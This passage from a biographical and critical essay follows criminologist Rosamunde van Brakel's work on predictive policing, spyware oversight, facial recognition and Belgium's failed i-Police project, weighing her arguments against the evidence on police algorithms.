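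Van Brakel had also talked to police officers about predictive policing. Many disliked following an algorithm because they felt it ignored their experience and their instinct about a neighbourhood, and in some cases police had stopped using the software. She worried that overreliance on technology would take away officers' discretion. But officers who rely on instinct may profile people, and she said in the same session that ethnic profiling by police had biased the arrest data.

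Van Brakel's strongest claim is that adjusting the technology cannot remove bias that comes from policing. In her view, removing it is possible "only if you solve the issues that are already there within policing". She also called profiling inherently discriminatory, but did not rule it out. She said police should admit the problem, ask whether profiling is proportionate in any context, and have safeguards before, during and after its use.

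Gavaghan was more hopeful about technical changes. He had pointed out earlier in the session that human decision-makers are flawed, so it is wrong to compare an algorithm with a perfect human. A biased tool could still be an improvement on the officers who would otherwise decide, even if van Brakel is right about where the bias comes from. Finding out would take the kind of evaluation that Belgium lacked.

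He also described a New Zealand trial of software that predicts crime hotspots. To avoid feedback loops, the police gave it data only on crimes that other people had reported, not those officers had found themselves. To see why this could help, suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, residents of each report 40 offences a month, and extra patrols find 10 more wherever they go. If the patrols start in the first district, the police will record 50 offences there and 40 in the second, and software that uses all the records will send the patrols back to the first. Software that uses only the residents' reports will count 40 in each district.

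But if people in the second district trust the police less and report only 30 offences, the forecast will predict more crime in the first district, although crime is the same in both. The patrols no longer widen the gap, but the data are still biased. The method is also of little use for offences that people rarely report, such as drug dealing. Gavaghan's proposal therefore deals with one important source of bias, but van Brakel is right that others remain.

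Another of Gavaghan's examples supports van Brakel's view. New Zealand officials removed ethnicity from a tool that predicts reoffending, and it made no difference to the results. He warned that other variables, such as where a person lives, can be close proxies for ethnicity.

When the peers asked about Britain, van Brakel praised the interdisciplinary ethics committee that West Midlands Police had set up to examine new technologies. She thought other countries should watch it as a possible model because it took a much broader view than Belgium, which focused on data protection. Her praise is in some tension with her article, which insists on oversight that is independent of the police. A committee created by a police force can ask better questions than a data protection authority, but the force may be able to ignore its conclusions.

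The ethics committee's chair, Marion Oswald, was also advising the Lords inquiry. In January 2021, she had spoken on the CPDP panel about public involvement in police oversight, which van Brakel moderated (Handelman, 2021, *Involving Data Subjects In Democratic Oversight Of Police-Use Of Surveillance Technologies*).

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee published *Technology rules* (2022) on 30 March 2022. It recommended a law setting out general principles, and an independent national body to set minimum scientific standards and certify each tool before police deploy it. According to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022), impact assessments would become mandatory, cover wider effects on society, and be open to the public. Police would have to enter their algorithms in a transparency register and would face penalties for incomplete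 entries. The committee also wanted the Home Office to encourage local or regional ethics committees.

Much of this matches van Brakel's evidence, especially the broader assessments and the ethics committees. Her influence is hard to isolate, though, because Joh and Gavaghan had also called for scrutiny before deployment, and the chair of the West Midlands committee was already advising the inquiry. The report also differs from her on timing. Certification before deployment still lets a force buy a tool first, and a force that has paid for a tool has a reason to press for its approval.

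The government replied on 23 June 2022. According to Hansard's *Technology Rules* (2022), the Lords debated the report on 28 November on a motion from the committee's chair, Baroness Hamwee.

### The spyware inquiry

On 30 August 2022 van Brakel spoke to PEGA, the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can collect huge amounts of data from a phone and secretly turn on its camera and microphone. Her remarks appear in *Wie Staatstrojaner gegen EU-Bürger eingesetzt werden* (2022), an unofficial, automated transcript with some errors, edited by Emilia Ferrarese for the German news site netzpolitik.org.

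Van Brakel applied her argument about oversight to the Pegasus spyware. She had no new information about who was using it and relied on press reports that the Belgian federal police had it, which the police would not confirm. Belgian officials said the rules for wiretapping covered Pegasus, but she thought it needed stricter safeguards because it collects more data and intrudes further, including on the target's family. It was also unclear how much access and control the software company kept. She used the airport case to question whether police carried out impact assessments before using such tools.

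She was less convincing on whether spyware is effective. She noted that new phones no longer had the weaknesses Pegasus exploited and asked why well-funded criminals would still use old phones. But Claudio Guarnieri of Amnesty International had told the same hearing that specialised companies search for new weaknesses and supply them to spyware makers, so fixing the known ones does not make spyware useless.

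The French member Gilles Lebreton thought her account of Belgium was grim. He contrasted it with France, where a special committee of magistrates and parliamentarians had to approve state surveillance. Van Brakel then softened her criticism, saying that Belgium had a good system in some respects because an investigating judge decides whether police may use a wiretap or similar technology, and a separate committee oversees the intelligence agencies. She still doubted that the judges had the expertise to assess new tools, and asked whether anyone had evaluated the French system.

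Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member, asked whether spyware had helped prevent crime or terrorism. Van Brakel replied that she had no idea, because there was no research on it and no funding to do any. She did not see how anyone could do a proper proportionality test "if you don't even know if the technology works".

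## Work on the harms of police algorithms, and present post, 2023 to 2026

After telling the European Parliament that nobody knew whether spyware worked, van Brakel continued to ask whether predictive policing worked. She and Lander Govaerts developed a way to describe the harm such systems can do, even when police use them legally.

### Rhizomatic harm

Their article, *Exploring the impact of algorithmic policing on social justice*, appeared online in 2024 and in print in *Theoretical Criminology* in February 2025. It came out of a project on human rights and accountability that De Hert led from 2021 to 2024. The project's page lists van Brakel as a collaborator, but her own profile lists her as a co-principal investigator.

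The article builds on zemiology, the study of social harm. Zemiologists think criminology pays too much attention to legally defined crimes and too little to the damage done by lawful policies, companies and institutions. This approach is useful for studying algorithmic policing because a police force can lose a neighbourhood's trust even when it follows every rule.

Van Brakel and Govaerts add technology to this picture, along with the relationships through which harm spreads. According to the University of Essex, where van Brakel presented the work in 2023, they draw on Deleuze and Guattari, surveillance studies, and science and technology studies. They call the result "rhizomatic harm", after the rhizome of her doctoral thesis. It emerges from many entry points and builds up in complex layers. The idea has four dimensions, which are easiest to understand with examples:

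- Collective harm affects a group, such as a neighbourhood whose residents stop calling the police.
- Relational harm passes between people. A mother may become ill with worry because police are watching her son.
- Cumulative harm grows over time. One police stop may be a nuisance, but a stop every week can change where a teenager dares to go.
- Intersectional harm depends on how disadvantages combine, for instance when a family is poor and also belongs to an ethnic minority.

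The authors also want to trace how processes at three levels produce harm. Macro processes are society-wide, such as a political preference for acting before crimes happen. Meso processes take place in organisations, for example when police and youth services agree to share a list of names. Micro processes are everyday encounters, such as an officer recognising a boy from the list and stopping him.

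Others had already connected algorithms with zemiology. Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of social harms in an algorithmic context*, used three well-documented failures to show how algorithms make bias systematic, spread harm faster and make it harder to notice. They concentrated on the macro and meso levels, so van Brakel and Govaerts's clearest addition is the micro level, including what happens inside a family. Their idea also covers how harm spreads and accumulates more fully than the "socio-technical harm" of van Brakel's 2021 article did.

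### Amsterdam's Top400

The article's main example is the Top400, a list of 400 people aged 12 to 24 in Amsterdam. According to a 2022 report by Fieke Jansen, which van Brakel quotes in her Cambridge chapter on AI and law enforcement, the young people listed "have not committed serious offences", but the city considers their behaviour a nuisance. An algorithm called ProKid+ has helped find children up to 16 who might become "a risk". Those on the list receive intensive counselling, and police keep them and their families under constant surveillance. In 2025 van Brakel described the list as still in use.

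She also cites the mother of a listed teenager, who blamed police harassment for her own mental and physical breakdown. The mother said she felt "like a prisoner" and ended up on cardiac monitoring. This is a clear example of relational harm, because she was not on the list herself. One account is not enough to establish how many families had the same experience, but a study of only the listed children would miss harm like hers.

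In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2025 handbook chapter, Van Brakel argues that the intervention after listing causes the most harm, both to the young people and to relatives such as their mothers. This partly answers the objection that the rhizome gives no obvious way to tell a major cause from a minor one. Her argument also implies that better software could achieve only so much, because a perfectly accurate algorithm would still send police to the same families. But a list that officers drew up by hand could do much the same harm if the same visits followed. The algorithm may add to the harm by finding more children, or by making their selection look objective and therefore harder to dispute.

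The case for the scheme depends on the intervention too. Counselling at 14 may keep someone out of prison at 20, and if the authorities wait for a serious offence, someone will already have been harmed. The Top400's other name, Veilig Alternatief ("safe alternative"), which appears in the master's thesis *Algorithmic Injustice*, fits this more hopeful purpose. Van Brakel herself recommends mentor programmes and youth sports to prevent crime, but she objects to combining such help with police surveillance. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare listed teenagers with similar unlisted ones, looking at both later offences and their families' health. Van Brakel found almost no official evaluations of predictive identification of any kind.

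### Evidence on predictive policing

More research exists on predictive mapping, but in her 2025 Cambridge chapter, Van Brakel calls the results inconclusive. If crime is already falling, a further fall after police buy new software is weak evidence that the software works. Companies often advertise the accuracy of their predictions, but a program may correctly predict next week's burglaries while the patrols it directs prevent none of them, or only move them a few streets away.

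The Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated a pilot of PRECOBS, a German burglary-prediction program, in Baden-Württemberg. It found only moderate effects and could not tell whether the software helped reduce burglary. Police in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart later stopped using PRECOBS because they had too little crime data for reliable predictions. Wim Hardyns and Anneleen Rummens reviewed the wider research, found no significant effects and called for more studies.

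Two other results in the chapter need correcting. As printed, it says the Dutch Police Academy concluded that CAS "does seem to prevent crime" but helps management. The "but" makes sense only if a "not" is missing from the first half. The chapter also gives a reliability of 70 percent for KeyCrime, a program used in Milan. The study it cites, by Andrey Bogomolov and colleagues (2014), predicted crime hotspots in London from demographic and mobile phone data, so the figure appears to belong to a different system.

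Better evidence on KeyCrime is fairly favourable. The economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni, in *Crime is Terribly Revealing* (2020), compared two police forces that took turns patrolling the same parts of Milan. The force with the software solved more robberies than the one without it. In Los Angeles, George Mohler and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial in which patrols followed either a computer forecast or one made by an analyst. Patrols using the computer forecast reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while those using the analyst's forecast had no significant effect. However, some of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, the company that sold the method.

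Journalists at The Markup later examined 23,631 predictions that the same company, by then called Geolitica, had made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of them, or less than one in 230, matched a crime that was later reported. The journalists looked only at places that police had not patrolled, so patrols cannot have deterred the predicted crimes. A forecast with so few hits might still beat chance, but it would be of little practical use.

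"Inconclusive" is therefore a fair description of the evidence for predictive mapping, although the chapter leaves out some of the best of it. The chapter's conclusion goes much further, urging policymakers to acknowledge that AI's social benefits "are still speculative while the harms have been empirically demonstrated". The source for this claim is an essay by Dan McQuillan about ChatGPT, not research on police. The claim is plainly too strong for AI in general, which has many measurable benefits outside policing. It is more plausible for predictive policing, but even there the harms and benefits are judged on different kinds of evidence. Documented cases can establish that a harm occurs, whereas van Brakel expects a measurable fall in crime before she accepts a benefit.

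The chapter is more convincing when it repeats the point she had made to both parliaments, that police cannot show an intrusion to be proportionate without evidence that the technology works. This puts the burden of proof on the police, so van Brakel does not need to prove that predictive policing fails. The police would still need a way to gather that evidence, so her position allows small, carefully supervised trials.

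### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament had proposed banning predictive identification in criminal justice. The final ban is narrower. The law allows place-based prediction, and bans assessing a person's risk of offending only when the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics.

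Because of the word "solely", a tool that scored children by their personality alone would be illegal, but one that combined a profile with records of earlier incidents might not be. Van Brakel writes that it remains to be seen whether interpretation and enforcement will protect people well enough.

This ban has applied since February 2025. According to Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *brAInfood* (2026), the EU later approved the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that changed some of the Act's other deadlines.

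The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's separate data protection law for policing, also applies, but only to personal data. Police often doubt that crime maps contain any. A representative of the Amsterdam police told the WRR project in 2015 that CAS did not process personal data. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey disagrees, because police use the maps to decide how to treat people in marked hotspots. If she is right, supervisors such as the COC could already examine these maps. The gap that van Brakel criticised in 2021 would then come partly from a narrow reading of the law.

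The directive gives people a right to human intervention when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, but the human may not be much of a safeguard. Ajay Sandhu and Peter Fussey found that many officers were sceptical of crime forecasts, while Fussey and other colleagues found that officers using facial recognition tended to defer to the algorithm. Officers provide no check on the software if they accept every match, and it is useless if they ignore every forecast. Van Brakel therefore wants human control to include the design and purchase of a system as well as its use.

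### Facial recognition and young people

*Acculturation and Acceleration*, her 2025 article in the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, is about how facial recognition affects young people at cultural and sporting events. She had given a talk with the same title that March at a conference in Nice on police facial recognition. Police already use the technology at such events. In 2023, for example, they scanned the crowd at a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff for people on a watchlist.

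Van Brakel set out her wider argument in an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper De Standaard. The AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition for certain purposes, such as searching for a terrorist after an attack. She argued that once national law permits its use, the equipment can be installed widely, even if police rarely switch it on. It can then be used for other purposes, or by a later government with less respect for human rights or hackers.

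She also warns of false matches, which disproportionately affect women and people with darker skin. At a festival of 50,000 people, software that wrongly flagged one face in 1,000 would produce about 50 false alerts, perhaps with no wanted person in the crowd. Better software would reduce that number, but it would not stop the software's use from spreading to new purposes, and might even encourage it. Her example of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot in 2005, is weaker because officers, not software, mistook him for a terrorist. His death shows how dangerous a false identification can be in a terrorist investigation, but not that facial recognition makes such mistakes more likely.

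### Palantir and i-Police

Van Brakel became a regular commentator in the Belgian press. In March 2025 she spoke to Knack about Hungary's use of facial recognition and to De Morgen about newsagents that use AI to check customers' ages. Knack interviewed her again that December, under a headline saying that police were already doing much more with AI than people thought. De Tijd quoted her on Palantir in August 2025, and De Morgen interviewed her in March 2026 about the company's arrival in Belgium, under a headline saying to think twice before working with it (Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists all five pieces on her profile).

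Palantir had sponsored CPDP while she was helping to run it. Her Cambridge chapter gives two reasons for caution about such suppliers. Police who cannot adjust a company's software themselves depend on the company for every change. Suppliers can also affect the law, as when Denmark changed its police law so that officers could use a Palantir platform.

Belgium's i-Police project shows that a European supplier can create similar problems. The government announced the project in 2016, after that year's terrorist attacks. It was meant to combine scattered police databases on one platform and use AI to help police assess risks and predict crime. In 2021 the government signed a 299-million-euro framework agreement with a consortium led by the French company Sopra Steria. Interior minister Bernard Quintin ended the project in December 2025 for lack of progress, after the state had paid the company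 75.8 million euros, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels public prosecutor investigates role of Justice Minister in i-Police* (2026).

Van Brakel responded in De Standaard on 15 January 2026. She blamed a narrow view of technology, driven partly by consultants and technology companies, and a policy culture that treats questions about human rights as obstacles to innovation. She wanted critical assessments before the government commits money, so that it can stop failing projects sooner. She also asked why scientists have to follow strict ethical rules when police experiments do not. For instance, a university researcher would normally need an ethics committee's approval to test a risk score on children, while a police force might run the same test as a pilot without that approval.

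Her colleague Lucas Melgaço made a related argument in *i-Police and the Politics of Promise*, published in The Brussels Times. He called the project "surveillance theatre", an idea he and van Brakel had developed from Bruce Schneier's "security theatre". The term describes technologies that politicians announce to look active and modern, rather than because the technology works. This may explain why the promises were so grand, but it explains less well why the government kept paying for nearly a decade.

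The Court of Audit gave a more detailed explanation in October 2026 and put the total cost at 139.4 million euros, according to Business AM's *Mislukking i-Police kostte belastingbetalers 139,4 miljoen euro, blijkt uit audit* (2026). That is about 64 million more than the payments to Sopra Steria that Quintin had reported. Van Brakel had asked in January how much the state spent on consultants and preparation before the 2021 contract, and that spending may account for part of the difference. About 21.6 million of the 30 million euros spent on software licences went to licences that are now useless.

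The project was supposed to begin with "quick wins", small early results that would show whether to continue. But nobody set clear goals for them, and the police committed tens of millions to later phases before evaluating the first trials. As a result, the state lost its bargaining power over the supplier. Quintin called the audit incomplete because it contained too little about Sopra Steria's responsibility, according to BRF's *Innenminister Quintin kritisiert Bericht des Rechnungshofes über i-Police* (2026).

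These findings strongly support van Brakel's call for assessment before spending. They are less relevant to her ethical criticism, because unclear goals, weak supervision and a shortage of skilled staff can ruin a payroll system as easily as a surveillance system, and i-Police failed before its AI could harm anyone.

Brussels prosecutors are examining Annelies Verlinden's role in the i-Police contract as part of a wider inquiry into embezzlement and possible conflicts of interest. Verlinden, now justice minister, awarded the contract as interior minister and had previously represented Sopra Steria as a lawyer. She denies any connection between that work and the contract, and prosecutors stressed that the investigation does not imply criminal liability, according to BRF's *I-Police* (2026). In November 2026 members of parliament agreed to question both ministers and the Court of Audit, as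 The Brussels Times' *Belgian parliament to question ministers over €139 million i-Police project* (2026) reported.

Van Brakel welcomed the government's plan to replace i-Police with smaller projects but thought it would not be enough. Problems with the app Focus soon supported her view. Antwerp police developed Focus, the only police technology whose benefits she had praised to the House of Lords in 2021. All Belgian police forces now use it, and its supporters had presented it as the successful replacement for i-Police. But the COC found that Focus does not always record who consults or changes a document, that access rights are too broad, and that inactive users can stay logged in for 14 hours (The Brussels Times' *I-Police successor also under fire* (2026)).

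The COC imposed no corrective measures. Its chairman, Frank Schuermans, said that shutting Focus down would paralyse police operations. This is perhaps the best evidence so far for van Brakel's 2021 argument that oversight comes too late. The COC has the power to ban a system but can hardly use that power once every police force depends on the system.

### Present post

Van Brakel is an assistant professor at VUB. Her university profile lists her in the Department of Interdisciplinary Studies of Law and in CRiS, while her page on the CRiS site lists the Fundamental Rights Research Centre instead of the department. In 2023 the University of Essex still listed her at LSTS. She has not necessarily changed jobs several times, because an academic can belong to a department and one or more research groups at once.

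Since 2021 she has taught and coordinated a master's course on the legal, ethical and social issues of artificial intelligence. In 2025–2026 she also taught sociology and the sociology of law to first-year students. She was a guest professor at Hasselt University from September 2023 to August 2024. She supervises or co-supervises four doctoral students and sits on the editorial board of *Panopticon*, a Dutch-language criminology journal.

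She leads VUB's part in SALVUS, an EU-funded project on online investigations of child sexual abuse, including undercover work. The project runs from June 2025 to May 2028. Its subject is a hard test for her views because the case for intrusive methods is much stronger here than it is for watching teenagers who are a nuisance. The crimes are grave, and police may have few other ways to find the offenders.

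In INFRASEC, a project that runs from January 2026 to the end of 2029, Van Brakel returns to the subject of her 2008 thesis. She and Rocco Bellanova, who leads the project at VUB, are comparing how different systems use algorithms for passenger security. Belgian and Swiss research funds pay for the project. In 2025, Van Brakel and Bellanova published a commentary with Matthias Leese and another colleague on how Europe is redesigning the exchange of air passenger data.

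Her newest subject is the use of predictive policing against fisheries crime, such as illegal fishing. She gave a talk on it in March 2026 and another with N. Knust in April. In June, the two chaired a panel on digital control of environmental crime. She calls the approach "more-than-human" because it also considers harm to animals and nature.

This could change the balance of her argument. In Amsterdam, police surveillance was the main source of the harm she described, and less of it would have helped the families. At sea, too little surveillance can also do harm, because illegal fishing may deplete the waters that other species and coastal communities depend on. Accurate predictions could help patrol boats protect them, but predictions based on biased records might repeatedly send patrols to small local boats while larger offenders escape.
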